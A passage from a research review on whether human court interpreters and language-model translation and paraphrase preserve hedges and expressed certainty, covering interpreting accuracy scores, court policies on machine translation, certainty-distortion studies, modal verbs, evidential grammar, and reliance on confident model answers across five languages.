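| "I think he knew." | Accurate | The English hedge weakens the claim as the Mandarin one does. |
| "As far as I'm concerned, he knew." | Partial | The words still present a personal view, but they no longer weaken the claim. |
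| "He knew." | Omitted | Nothing in the English corresponds to the hedge. |

The lower two grades are hard to tell apart. Yi and colleagues call a version partial if it turns the hedge into a plain declaration, and "He knew" is also a plain declaration. The table is based on the assumption that a partial version must keep some trace of the original phrase.

If an accurate hedge earned one point, a partial one half a point and an omitted one nothing, an interpreter who conveyed 12 of 20 hedges accurately and four partially would score 14 out of 20, or 0.70. (These weights are only for illustration.)

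The raters' agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters would have agreed on half of the features by chance, a kappa of 0.89 means they agreed on about 94%. This is high for judgements about tone and force. It shows that trained people can apply the criteria consistently, but jurors may not notice the same differences.

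The score has two limitations for testing machines. Its three grades apply to features of the original, so they do not cover a hedge that the interpreter adds. When the defendant said "Es una casa chica" and the interpreter added "Well", there would be nothing to grade, because the original had no discourse marker. The score also doesn't show the direction of a change. Two interpreters could both get 0.70, one by making the witness sound surer and the other by making him sound calmer.

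Grading is also slow, because the study involved more than 45,000 separate decisions. Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska (2026), in *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance*, tested whether a language model could share this work. They gave ChatGPT-4o transcripts of 42 English-to-Polish interpretations and compared the errors it marked with those found by two trained people. With the best instructions, the overlap on omissions reached 85%, but when the model worked through many transcripts in a row, the overlap sometimes fell below 10%. ChatGPT-4o is now old, and newer models may be more consistent, but like any LLM judge they would need checking against human grades.

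### What made interpreters more accurate

Consecutive interpreters kept significantly more of the speaker's manner than simultaneous interpreters did. The mode of interpreting accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores once the other factors were set aside. One simultaneous interpreter told Yi and colleagues that some features "happened in a split second" and that there was no time to include them. This supports Lee's view that time pressure matters.

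Interpreters who could see the speakers on video scored higher on average than those who had only sound. The p-value was 0.016, well below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, yet Yi and colleagues describe the effect as not significant. The other figures in the analysis are consistent with 0.016, so the description is probably wrong. Some interpreters who had only sound said that they concentrated better without video, but their group's scores do not suggest that it helped them.

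More experienced interpreters also did better. The correlation between years of experience and accuracy was 0.38 for the lawyers' questions and 0.44 for the defendant's answers. Practice may have improved them, or people who interpret badly may leave the profession early.

Neither certification nor specialised training was significantly associated with accuracy. The study could barely test certification, because 48 of the 50 interpreters held the same certificate. For training, the correlation was 0.14, and in a group of 50 it would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It does not show that there was one, although Yi and colleagues conclude that formally trained interpreters were more accurate.

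Asked afterwards, 82% of the interpreters said they would actively reproduce discourse markers and features of style, which is more than Hale's recordings would suggest. The rest said they left some out, often because fillers and repetitions seemed irrelevant. One interpreter kept every "um" after seeing barristers press witnesses harder for hesitating.

### What courts let machines do

The National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts in the United States, published the guide *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025). The guide states that "courts should never use machine translation for court events", and its definition of machine translation includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It also advises courts not to use machine translation to explain legal rights or procedures. It allows machine translation for short, simple exchanges outside the courtroom, and for drafting documents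 that a professional translator then reviews.

Some courts already work within these limits. The Superior Court in Orange County, California, translates documents into Spanish and Vietnamese with a customised Microsoft system. NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation* describes how certified translators and interpreters check the results. A presentation by the South Dakota Unified Judicial System lists a pilot project in Virginia that uses AI to help interpret at the clerk's window.

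Spulak's case against machines in the courtroom rests mainly on errors of content, including imprecise legal terms, wrong pronouns and potentially mistranslated hearing dates. A 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions found that Google Translate was 94% accurate in Spanish and 55% accurate in Armenian, but translation systems have improved a great deal since. These objections would be much weaker against a newer system that got every date and legal term right, but such a system could still omit a witness's "I think".

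Wisconsin lawmakers proposed to go much further with AB 292, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would have let courts use AI "in lieu of or in addition to" a qualified interpreter. Slator's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Could See Courts Introduce AI Interpreting and Translation* reports that each court could have decided for itself, in criminal as well as civil cases. Supporters pointed to a shortage of interpreters that had forced judges to delay hearings. Wisconsin listed 71 certified Spanish court interpreters, 31 of whom lived in other states. The American Translators Association reported that by 23 June 2025 the bill and its Senate counterpart had stalled in committee and a new bill with broader wording was on the way. The Supreme Court of Ohio was considering a more cautious rule that would have let AI assist with translation but not interpret in any substantive proceeding.

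In Britain, three language companies gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in November 2024. The transcript, the Public Services Committee's *Interpreting and translation in the Courts Service* (2024), records divided opinion on AI. One committee member quoted the chair of the Bar Council, who thought the growth of AI in the legal sector was inevitable, and a justice minister, who said it was "not appropriate to introduce AI in the courts".

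The companies selling the technology were surprisingly cautious about using it in courtrooms. Reggie Mitchell of Speechmatics expected AI interpreting to become feasible within one or two years, but thought it would suit police work better than a court that needs a verbatim record. In court, he said, a person would at least have to check the output. He explained that such systems use one model to turn speech into text, a second to translate the text, and a third to turn the translation into speech. If the first model leaves out an "um" or a shaky tone of voice, the second cannot restore it.

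The committee also heard that machines are weakest in less widely used languages, where courts need them most because interpreters are harder to find. Companies have the most data for widely used languages, and the most reason to invest in them. Parallel Parliament's *Crown Court Criminal Case Backlog Debate* (2025) records that a speaker in the Lords passed on the view of the CIOL, a professional body for linguists, in March 2025. The CIOL thought AI was very unlikely in the near term to be more than a support tool for human interpreters, at least without major risks and legal challenges.

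The World Health Organization tested Wordly, a commercial AI interpreting system, for use at its meetings. According to the American Translators Association, only one of 90 tests received a passing grade, and even that one contained errors that could have embarrassed the organisation. In another, the system confused Hamas with the United States. The association represents translators and interpreters, so it has an interest in the result. The tests took place no later than June 2025 and covered only one product, interpreting speeches at meetings. They are good evidence that Wordly was not ready then, but they provide little evidence about the best systems at the end of 2026.

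By May 2026, professional opinion on AI had softened, though not about its use in courts. In an article from Medianet (2026), the interpreting researcher Ludmila Stern said the question was now how translators and interpreters would use AI, not whether they would. She still thought a human interpreter was essential "in situations where accuracy really matters".

### From interpreters to machines

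The research on human interpreters suggests an argument about machines:

1. The style of testimony affects how credible a witness seems.
2. Interpreters alter the style of testimony.
3. Language models alter style when they translate.
4. Therefore, a language model that interprets for a witness will alter how credible she seems.

The experiments with mock jurors support the claim that style affects credibility, but the effect depends on the feature. In Berk-Seligson's experiments, hedges lowered a witness's ratings and polite forms raised them, so a model that dropped both could leave the witness's overall credibility roughly unchanged. Predicting the direction of the change requires knowing which features the model alters and by how much.

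The claim about interpreters is also well supported, by recordings from two countries, but the conclusion does not depend on it. If style affects credibility and models alter style, models could alter credibility even if every human interpreter were perfect. The work on interpreters still matters because it shows that a change made in translation can affect what the listener thinks of the witness.

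The evidence on models comes mostly from written text. Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty when models reworded English, and Havaldar and colleagues measured changes in politeness across languages. Neither team used courtroom testimony. A model might treat a witness's "I think" differently from the same words in a scientific summary, especially if it is told to translate everything verbatim.

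The largest gap in the evidence is how jurors judge a witness who speaks through a machine. The experiments by Berk-Seligson, Hale, Hosch and colleagues, and Tang give no direct evidence on this because they all tested human interpreting. Jurors might react less to a hedge in a synthetic voice because they blame the software for it, or they might trust the machine completely and attribute every word to the witness.

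To test this directly, researchers could take recorded testimony from several Spanish-speaking witnesses and prepare two English versions of each, one from a qualified court interpreter and one from a model. The same actor would read both, so that any difference in listeners' ratings came from the words. Another group would hear the model's version in a synthetic voice, to show whether the voice matters. Spanish speakers would rate the original, as they did in Hale's study. To detect differences as small as those in Tang's study, the groups would have to be several times larger than hers.

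The key result is how far each English version moves a witness's rating from the one Spanish speakers gave. Suppose Spanish speakers rate a witness 3.0 for credibility, while English speakers rate her 3.5 through the human interpreter and 3.3 through the model. The model changed her rating less than the interpreter did, so it would be unfair to reject the model while accepting the interpreter. The researchers should measure the distance for each witness separately, because an interpreter who helps one witness and harms another could look perfect on average.

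Even if the average distances were equal, a machine's errors could be worse for the justice system. Hale's interpreters erred in different directions, so the effect on a defendant depended partly on which interpreter was working that day. If every court in a state used the same model and it tended to remove hedges, it would make hesitant witnesses sound surer across many cases. But if someone measures a consistent error, it is easier to find and correct than the habits of hundreds of individual interpreters.

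The comparison should also use an interpreter the court could get. An experienced professional working consecutively is a demanding standard, and a court that can find one has little reason to risk using a machine. For a language with no qualified interpreter nearby, the alternatives may be a long delay or an untrained bilingual relative. Hale's review includes a case outside court in which a father told his daughter, in Italian, to tell a man that he was an idiot, and she instead told the man, "My father won't accept your offer."

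## Whether translation keeps the certainty of a claim

Human interpreters remove some hedges and add others, so a fair test of a machine has to count changes in both directions. The certainty difference, δ = c(output) − c(source), gives the size and direction of the change in one text. To describe a whole set of texts, Belem and colleagues use a distortion rate, which is the share of texts whose expressed certainty changed at all. It has an upward and a downward part:

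distortion rate = share with δ > 0 + share with δ < 0.

An average of δ cannot replace this rate. Suppose a model translates four sentences from a doctor's letter, with these results (in English, with invented scores):

| Source | c(source) | Translation | c(output) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tablets may cause dizziness. | 0.5 | The tablets cause dizziness. | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| The wrist is probably broken. | 0.7 | There is a slight chance that the wrist is broken. | 0.3 | −0.4 |
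| The infection has gone. | 0.9 | The infection has gone. | 0.9 | 0 |
| The rash might be an allergy. | 0.4 | The rash might be an allergy. | 0.4 | 0 |

The average δ is zero, but the distortion rate is 50%, because the model made 25% of the sentences more certain and 25% less certain. Someone who saw only the average would think the translations had kept the certainty of every sentence, but a change like these might lead a patient with a broken wrist to skip the X-ray.

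The rate has its own weakness, because a slight change counts as much as a large one. It also depends heavily on how small a difference the researcher treats as a change.

### Through 17 languages and back

In *CONFI-Lingual*, Chechelnitsky, Ganesh Lakshmy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate English sentences into each of 17 languages, from Arabic and Mandarin to Quechua and Scottish Gaelic, and then back into English. Each sentence combined a piece of trivia with a phrase expressing confidence or doubt, such as "I'm 100% certain that bananas are in fact berries." This produced 210 back-translations per language, or 3,570 in total.

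To score the sentences, the researchers used data from an earlier experiment that measured how often people were willing to rely on a language model's answer when it contained a particular phrase. They trained a regressor, a program that learns to predict a number, to estimate this percentage from the text. Their c therefore measures a sentence's effect on English readers rather than the number of hedges it contains. On phrases that were not in the regressor's training data, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's actual reliance.

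Chechelnitsky and colleagues ignored any change in confidence smaller than 0.0321, the standard deviation of all the changes. With this threshold, 74.6% of the back-translations kept their confidence, 15.2% became more confident and 10.2% less confident.

The 74.6% figure is almost no evidence of how well GPT-4o preserved confidence, because the threshold for "unchanged" scales with the standard deviation of the changes. If every change had been ten times as large, the standard deviation would have been too, and the same 74.6% would have counted as unchanged. In any bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, about 68% of the values lie within one standard deviation. Comparing increases with decreases is more informative, because a threshold that is too high or too low affects both.

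That comparison has a different problem. The paper prints its formula as

ΔC = C(S) − C(B),

where S is the source and B the back-translation. With this formula, a positive result means that the text lost confidence, but Chechelnitsky and colleagues describe positive changes as increases. If they calculated the differences as printed and then counted the positive ones as increases, the finding is backwards, and GPT-4o made 15.2% of the sentences less confident and 10.2% more confident.

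The formula is probably a misprint. In one example, "I'm pretty certain it's" came back from Kannada as "it may be surprising that", which the researchers correctly call a decrease in certainty. But they could have judged this from the wording alone, so the example does not show whether the formula is misprinted. Anyone with the data could find out by checking whether the number for that sentence is positive or negative. Until someone does, the study is only moderate evidence that translation makes text sound more certain.

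The regressor's error also leaves some doubt. It averaged 0.314, which is about ten times the threshold for a change if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Much of the error may cancel out when the regressor scores two similar sentences, but the study has no human ratings of the back-translations to confirm this.

Ten of the 17 languages had significantly more increases than decreases. The other seven were Mandarin, Japanese, Telugu, Kazakh, Indonesian, Quechua and Nepali. At the average rates, a language would have about 32 increases and 21 decreases among its 210 sentences. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so those seven may still have the same tendency without the test detecting it.

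Seven of the eight languages in the same family as English, Indo-European, had a significant tilt, but only three of the nine unrelated languages did. These results suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusion, which states that the tilt is more likely in languages less similar to English.

For six languages, the researchers also compared the change in confidence with CometKiwi's score for translation quality. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was significant. They were also close to zero when the researchers ignored the direction of the change. CometKiwi rated only the translation out of English, so it could not detect a hedge that GPT-4o lost when translating back into English. The result still agrees with what Havaldar and colleagues found for style, and a developer has no reason to expect the system with the best CometKiwi score to preserve certainty best.

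### Rewriting in the same language

The experiments by Belem and colleagues involved only English, so their results are evidence about rewriting and not about translation.

The researchers used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences because these contained a hedge or another sign of how certain the radiologist was. The models paraphrased all the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. One radiologist had written that a chronic lung disease was one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. The model Qwen3 dropped the hedge and attributed the space to the disease.

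The researchers first tried existing classifiers that score the certainty of each text separately. These gave nearly every text a high score and did not distinguish fairly confident sentences from very confident ones, so the researchers switched to an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, that compares two texts directly. The judge had to write out what made each text sound certain or uncertain before choosing between them. In the check against 129 people, its correlation with the human consensus was 0.16 higher than the best classifier's.

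The table gives the distortion rates as percentages. The last two columns show the ratio of upward to downward changes, so a number above 1 means the model more often made text more certain than less certain.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Up/down, science | Up/down, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
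| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. Llama was the clear exception and more often made the radiologists' claims less certain.

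Very tentative sentences have more room to become surer than to become less sure, so a set of mostly tentative sentences would show a net rise in certainty even if a model's errors were random. Belem and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty source sentences. In the scientific texts, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50–75% of the low-certainty sentences but weakened only 20–50% of the high-certainty ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the sentences that already sounded confident.

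The news rewrites changed most, partly because Claude and Gemini used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which leave little room for doubt. Journalists write like this too. The judge found a change from the scientific findings in 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about them, well below the rate for any of the models. The journalists had not received the same instructions as the models, so the comparison is only rough.

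Larger models still had the problem. In the news task, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but it was slightly higher for GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than for GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%). The direction of GPT-5.4's changes depended on the task. It weakened 31.0% of the scientific findings and strengthened 15.1%, but when it paraphrased X-ray reports, it strengthened 16.2% of the sentences and weakened only 2.8%. A developer therefore could not correct this model by making all of its output a little more cautious. All of these models are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

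The researchers then extended the test to 500 whole abstracts of academic papers, which the models paraphrased, simplified or summarized. Only 15–25% of the claims changed in certainty, but increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers have not checked this version of the judge against human ratings, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

### Repetition, instructions and word choice

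Because people often pass a text through a model more than once, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. Most of the change in the scientific texts happened in the first paraphrase, while the change in the X-ray reports kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of their sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. X-ray reports contain about three times as many expressions of certainty and doubt per hundred words as the scientific texts, so more of these remain to be lost after the first paraphrase.

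The same thing could happen to a document that someone translates, summarizes and then translates again. But this is a guess, since the experiment didn't involve translation.

The researchers also tried to reduce the distortion by adding instructions. They first told the models to preserve the meaning, then also to avoid adding unsupported content, and then also to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings, and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. With only the first two, the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The third removed most of this imbalance, so that increases and decreases were about equally common.

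This happened in the doctor's letter, where the errors averaged zero even though half of the sentences were wrong. Balanced errors might satisfy a newspaper that publishes hundreds of rewritten findings, but they would not satisfy a patient who receives one letter.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, raised distortion by 9–20%, though in other research it reduced the loss of information. Most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain. Language models usually pick each word partly at random from the most probable candidates, but developers often use greedy decoding to get predictable output.

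These experiments show that a model can inflate certainty even within a single language, so when a translation sounds more certain than its source, the difference between the languages is not the only possible cause. However, the rates do not carry over to translation. Unlike a paraphrase, a translation is supposed to stay close to the original, which might protect the hedges. But a translator also has to replace every word, including the hedges, and the other language may have no exact equivalent.

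### "May" in French medicine and Hong Kong law

English modal verbs such as "may", "might" and "must" often have no exact equivalent in other languages. French *peut*, the present tense of *pouvoir*, can mean "can" or "may". A translator who writes that a treatment *peut réduire* pain leaves it unclear whether the treatment is able to reduce pain or might do so. The conditional form, *pourrait réduire*, is more cautious.

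Martikainen (2019), in *Post-Editing Neural MT in Medical LSP*, examined how DeepL translated verbs that express uncertainty in English medical research abstracts into French. In 155 sentences, "may" introduced a possible benefit of a treatment. Martikainen judged that DeepL had made 142 of them too positive, usually by using *pouvoir* in the present tense. DeepL made far fewer errors with the other verbs. "Might" came out too strong in 3 of 20 sentences, "could" in none of 16, "suggest" in 1 of 31, and "appear" in none of 19.

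DeepL had more trouble with negative results. A trial that finds no evidence of an effect has not shown there is no effect, but French translations can easily lose this distinction. Martikainen found a distortion in 218 of 386 phrases with "no" or "any".

Master's students then corrected the translations but left 135 of the 142 strengthened sentences as they were. This may mean that people overlook the problem or do not think it is one. Eight of the students were not native speakers of French. One of the article's peer reviewers thought some of the supposedly biased translations were fine, and another asked what an unbiased translation of "may" would look like. Martikainen replied that the judgements were partly subjective and drew on the majority opinion of medical specialists in earlier research. DeepL's 2019 system is now mainly of historical interest, but *peut* is still ambiguous.

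More recent evidence comes from law. *Epistemic modality in translated and non-translated English court judgments of Hong Kong* points out that judges use expressions of probability to build their reasoning and to protect it from challenge. Modals in judgments also state duties and permissions, and the same modal can be used either way. "The tenant may leave" can mean that the tenant is allowed to leave or that he might leave.

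*Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts* (Su, Kwok and Liu, 2026) compared GPT-4 with human translators on 50 Hong Kong judgments in Chinese and English. The study looked for changes in the type of modal meaning (such as obligation instead of probability), its strength, and whether the text presents a statement as the writer's own view or as an objective fact. GPT-4 kept the basic patterns but made more changes than the human translators and used a narrower range of modal expressions.

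A narrow range matters because judges use "might", "may well" and "is likely to" to express different degrees of probability. If a translator uses "may" for all of them, some claims become stronger and others weaker, and the average could stay the same, so more changes do not necessarily mean that GPT-4 made the judges sound surer. Some of the changes may also have been good, since a translator sometimes has to alter the grammar of a modal to preserve its meaning.

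### Languages that mark the evidence in their grammar

Some languages require speakers to show how they know something. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) describes evidential markers as signs of whether a speaker witnessed an event, inferred it or heard about it. In Turkish, the past-tense ending *-di* is for events the speaker witnessed, and *-miş* is for hearsay and inference. *Suna eski kocasını affetti* means "Suna forgave her ex-husband" and shows that the speaker knows this first-hand. Changing *affetti* to *affetmiş* shows that the speaker only heard about it or inferred it.

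English speakers can add "apparently" to show that they did not witness an event, but they don't have to. A model that translates the Turkish *affetmiş* as "forgave" gets the event right but omits the ending's indication that the speaker was not there. In court, this could make hearsay look like eyewitness testimony. Even a model that keeps this information has to choose between "She must have forgiven him", which presents an inference and sounds fairly sure, and "I heard that she forgave him", which reports what someone else said, because the Turkish ending does not show which is right.

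The English sentence "Suna forgave her ex-husband" does not indicate how the speaker knows, but the Turkish verb usually has to. If a model translating into Turkish uses *-di* by default, the translation may imply first-hand knowledge that the speaker never claimed.

People also find this difficult. In *Lost in translation, apparently*, Tosun and Filipović (2022) asked Turkish–English bilinguals to translate sentences in both directions, and found that they translated first-hand information more accurately than second-hand information. In *Machine translation*, Tosun (2024) tested whether 36 bilinguals would notice a missing evidential. They saw sentences beside what they believed were machine translations, and judged whether each translation was accurate. Tosun had edited the translations herself, so the experiment does not measure any system's error rate.

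Each participant's score was the share of accurate translations they accepted minus the share of inaccurate ones they accepted. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0. For second-hand information translated from Turkish into English, participants who learned English after the age of 12 averaged −0.22, and those who learned it earlier averaged 0.00. Neither group could reliably tell when "apparently" was missing. A bilingual friend or colleague who checks a machine translation may therefore approve it without noticing that it states a rumour as fact.

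A translator working into Japanese sometimes has to add a hedge. Japanese speakers can say directly that they feel cold or lonely, but to say that someone else does, they normally need an expression such as "seems" or "is showing signs of". *Haha wa samui*, a word-for-word version of "My mother is cold", sounds as if a mother is speaking about herself. *Haha wa samusō da* ("My mother appears to feel cold") is correct.

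In *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar*, Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues (2025) had two small models translate "My mother is" followed by "cold", "embarrassed", "lonely" or "pain" into Japanese, 100 times for each word. Llama 3 used the expression that Japanese grammar requires in 32 of its 400 translations, all of them for "embarrassed". Weblab, a model designed for Japanese, used it in 137 and found another grammatical solution in 69, but almost always failed on "lonely" and "pain". The researchers also show GPT-4o making the same kind of mistake.

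They blame tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces before processing it. Llama 3 has no good way to split some Japanese adjectives when an evidential ending follows them, so it assigns the correct form a very low probability. This explains some of the results, but Llama 3 splits "cold" and "pain" without difficulty and still never produced an evidential for either. The study covers four sentences and models that are now old, so it shows that the problem exists but provides little evidence of how common it is today.

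The Japanese case also shows a problem with measuring certainty by counting hedges. The correct translation contains a "seems" that the English does not, so a hedge count would show a loss of certainty. Translating the Japanese literally back into English might suggest the same loss. Finding out whether Japanese speakers hear any doubt in that "seems" would require asking them.

Developers have begun to include evidentials in their data. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project to translate 1,600 languages, lists direct, reported and inferred forms among the grammatical features its developers used to create a collection of texts.

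### Possible causes

The mismatch between languages best explains cases such as *peut* and *-miş*, where the errors cluster around particular words or suffixes. It predicts that errors will differ between language pairs, with some errors making the text more certain and others less. It cannot explain why models inflate certainty when they reword English in English.

Training could explain that. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgements of which answers are better. Belem and colleagues cite Zhou and others, who found that models begin to prefer strengtheners (words such as "definitely") after this second stage, and that the people making those judgements penalize expressions of uncertainty. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models* (2025), models often use strengtheners in wrong answers in French, German,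 Japanese and Mandarin as well as in English, although they hedge more in Japanese than in English.

Those studies were about answering questions, and a model that answers too confidently might still translate a hedge correctly. Training chatbots to please their users also can't be the only cause, because DeepL's 2019 system, a dedicated translator without that training, strengthened "may" in nine sentences out of ten.

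A third possibility is that models default to the most familiar wording. The greedy decoding results fit this well, since the text expressed more certainty when the models always chose the most probable word. This would also explain why the scientific findings changed more than the X-ray reports. A model's training data probably includes many sentences about coffee and heart disease, but none about a particular patient's chest. Belem and colleagues tested the related idea that models strengthen the claims they believe and weaken the ones they doubt, and found almost no relationship.

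Language models may learn from human translations to leave out modal verbs. *Transvocal stance in academic translation* (Huang, Jia and Li, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which translators of Chinese abstracts often omitted these verbs, and the English translations sounded more assertive than abstracts written in English. The paper's own results were more mixed, as translators mostly kept the authors' expressions of certainty when presenting findings. If models learned the habit from such translations, they would omit modals even if training did not reward confidence.

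Simpler sentence structure might also make translated claims sound more certain. *The Pen is Mightier Than the Algorithm?* (Huang, Yao and Li, 2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 used fewer subordinate clauses than human translators when translating Chinese abstracts. Many academic hedges depend on such clauses. In "The results suggest that the drug works", for example, the main clause hedges the claim in the subordinate clause, so a model that simplifies the sentence to "The drug works" removes the hedge. The study did not measure hedges, so this connection is speculative.

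Researchers could separate these causes by having a model translate the same hedged sentences before and after its training on human judgements. If only the later translations were more certain than the originals, that training would be the cause. If both sets were more certain in every language, familiar wording would be the better explanation. If the errors followed particular words in particular pairs of languages, the mismatch would be the better explanation.

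## Whether a hedge has the same effect on readers in different languages

A translation can keep every hedge and still change how sure a text sounds. Suppose an English doctor writes to a patient, "I think the rash is an allergy to prawns," and a translator uses the standard Japanese equivalent of "I think", *to omoimasu*. Japanese speakers often end sentences this way even when they have little doubt. An English patient might conclude that the doctor is guessing and ask for a test, while a Japanese patient might take the phrase as politeness and stop eating prawns.

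This translation has formal equivalence, but it lacks effect equivalence if patients really do react so differently. Berk-Seligson and Hale similarly disagreed about whether Spanish speakers discount a witness's hedges.

### Keeping the hedge or its effect

The case for formal equivalence is that the doctor chose to hedge, and the translator's job is to report that choice. Anyone who knows both languages can check that "I think" is still there. A translator who adjusts for readers' habits has to guess those habits, and may write "I am not at all sure, but it could be an allergy", which the doctor never said.

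How strongly a hedge signals doubt depends on how people use it. If Japanese speakers add *to omoimasu* to claims they are sure of, the phrase is a weaker sign of doubt than "I think", and a translator who uses it for a doctor's "I think" understates the doctor's doubt.

The case for effect equivalence is that patients act on what they read, and the same diagnosis should not lead to different decisions just because of the language. But decisions depend on more than how patients understand the words. Japanese patients might rely on a hedged diagnosis because they hear little doubt in it, or because they trust doctors more. If they hear too little doubt, the translator should choose a stronger hedge. If they trust doctors more, a stronger hedge would misreport how sure this doctor is in order to change patients' attitude to doctors in general, which is not the translator's job.

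Unhedged statements can help separate the two explanations. Suppose 80% of English patients would rely on "The rash is an allergy" and 40% on the version with "I think". If the Japanese figures are 90% and 50%, the hedge lowers reliance by 40 points in both languages, and the translator has nothing to correct. If they are 80% and 60%, the Japanese hedge has only half the effect of the English one.

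A translator should therefore try to preserve the reader's impression of how sure the writer is, and let the reader decide how to act on it. This narrow kind of effect equivalence still requires evidence about readers, so a court that wants interpretations it can check has good reason to prefer the formal rule, which doesn't require such evidence.

### How models hedge in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examined how models express certainty and how readers respond. It built on *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which covered only English and recruited all its participants in the United States. The new study added French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

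The researchers asked ten people per language to write phrases expressing certainty and uncertainty. They put the ten most common phrases into sample answers, half of them certain and half uncertain, as examples for the models. GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all released in 2024, then answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and added a phrase of their own to each answer. The researchers repeated this with three sets of samples.

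Three people per language rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. The researchers counted ratings of 1–2 as weak, 3–5 as moderate and 6–7 as strong. For the Llama models, they used classifiers that were trained on these ratings and were about 78% accurate.

Linguists had already found that Japanese speakers use many weak expressions and that German and Mandarin speakers use more strong ones, and GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Weak phrases made up 59% of its phrases in Japanese, compared with 4% in English and 9% in French. Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

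These percentages exclude answers in which the model failed to add a phrase in the right format. GPT-4o succeeded in 89% of attempts in French, but only 29% in English and 23% in Mandarin. The included answers may therefore come from different kinds of questions in each language.

The categories also depend on how people in each language understood the phrases. The Japanese raters classed *to omou* ("I think", the plain form of *to omoimasu*) as weak, while the French and German raters classed its literal equivalents, *je pense que* and *ich denke, dass*, as moderate. This suggests that literal equivalents can differ in strength, but each language had different raters, who may have used the scale differently.

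The researchers defined a model's overconfidence rate as the share of its strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o this was 11% in English, 15–16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. Part of the difference arose because GPT-4o answered fewer questions correctly in the other languages (76–78%, compared with 81% in English).

### Whether readers rely on the answer

To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", appeared above the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely". The participant chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer later. Five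 of the 30 answers had no expression of certainty or doubt.

The researchers multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that people relied on by the share that were wrong. They call the result the overreliance risk. The table gives the figures as percentages.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong phrases | 66.34 | 54.54 | 61.90 | 78.91 |
| GPT-4o: wrong when strongly worded | 11.26 | 15.97 | 15.42 | 14.85 |
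| GPT-4o: overreliance risk | 7.47 | 8.71 | 9.55 | 11.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B: wrong when strongly worded | 35.63 | 42.83 | 66.39 | 53.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B: overreliance risk | 23.64 | 23.36 | 41.10 | 41.93 |

The English reliance figure is an average over all three bilingual groups, so it is a poor baseline for any one of them. The French–English bilinguals responded to phrases in their two languages in roughly the same way, so French probably falls 12 points below the English average because this group was less willing than the others to rely on an AI in either language. Part of the 13-point gap for Japanese may have a similar cause.

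The better evidence comes from comparing each person's choices in two languages. The Japanese–English bilinguals relied more on answers in Japanese than in English, whether the answers contained hedges, moderate phrases or strong ones. The researchers conclude that people discount Japanese hedges, but this alone would not explain why the bilinguals also relied more on "I am certain" in Japanese. A general trust in Japanese answers doesn't explain the increase well either, because the researchers report it only for answers that expressed some certainty or doubt.

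### How readers can cancel out a model's caution

A model that hedges more in one language does not necessarily make its readers more careful. Overall reliance is

share of confident answers × reliance on them + share of hedged answers × reliance on them.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers, out of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Readers rely on a confident answer | 70% | 75% |
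| Hedged answers, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Readers rely on a hedged answer | 30% | 40% |
| Answers relied on | 42 + 12 = 54 | 30 + 24 = 54 |

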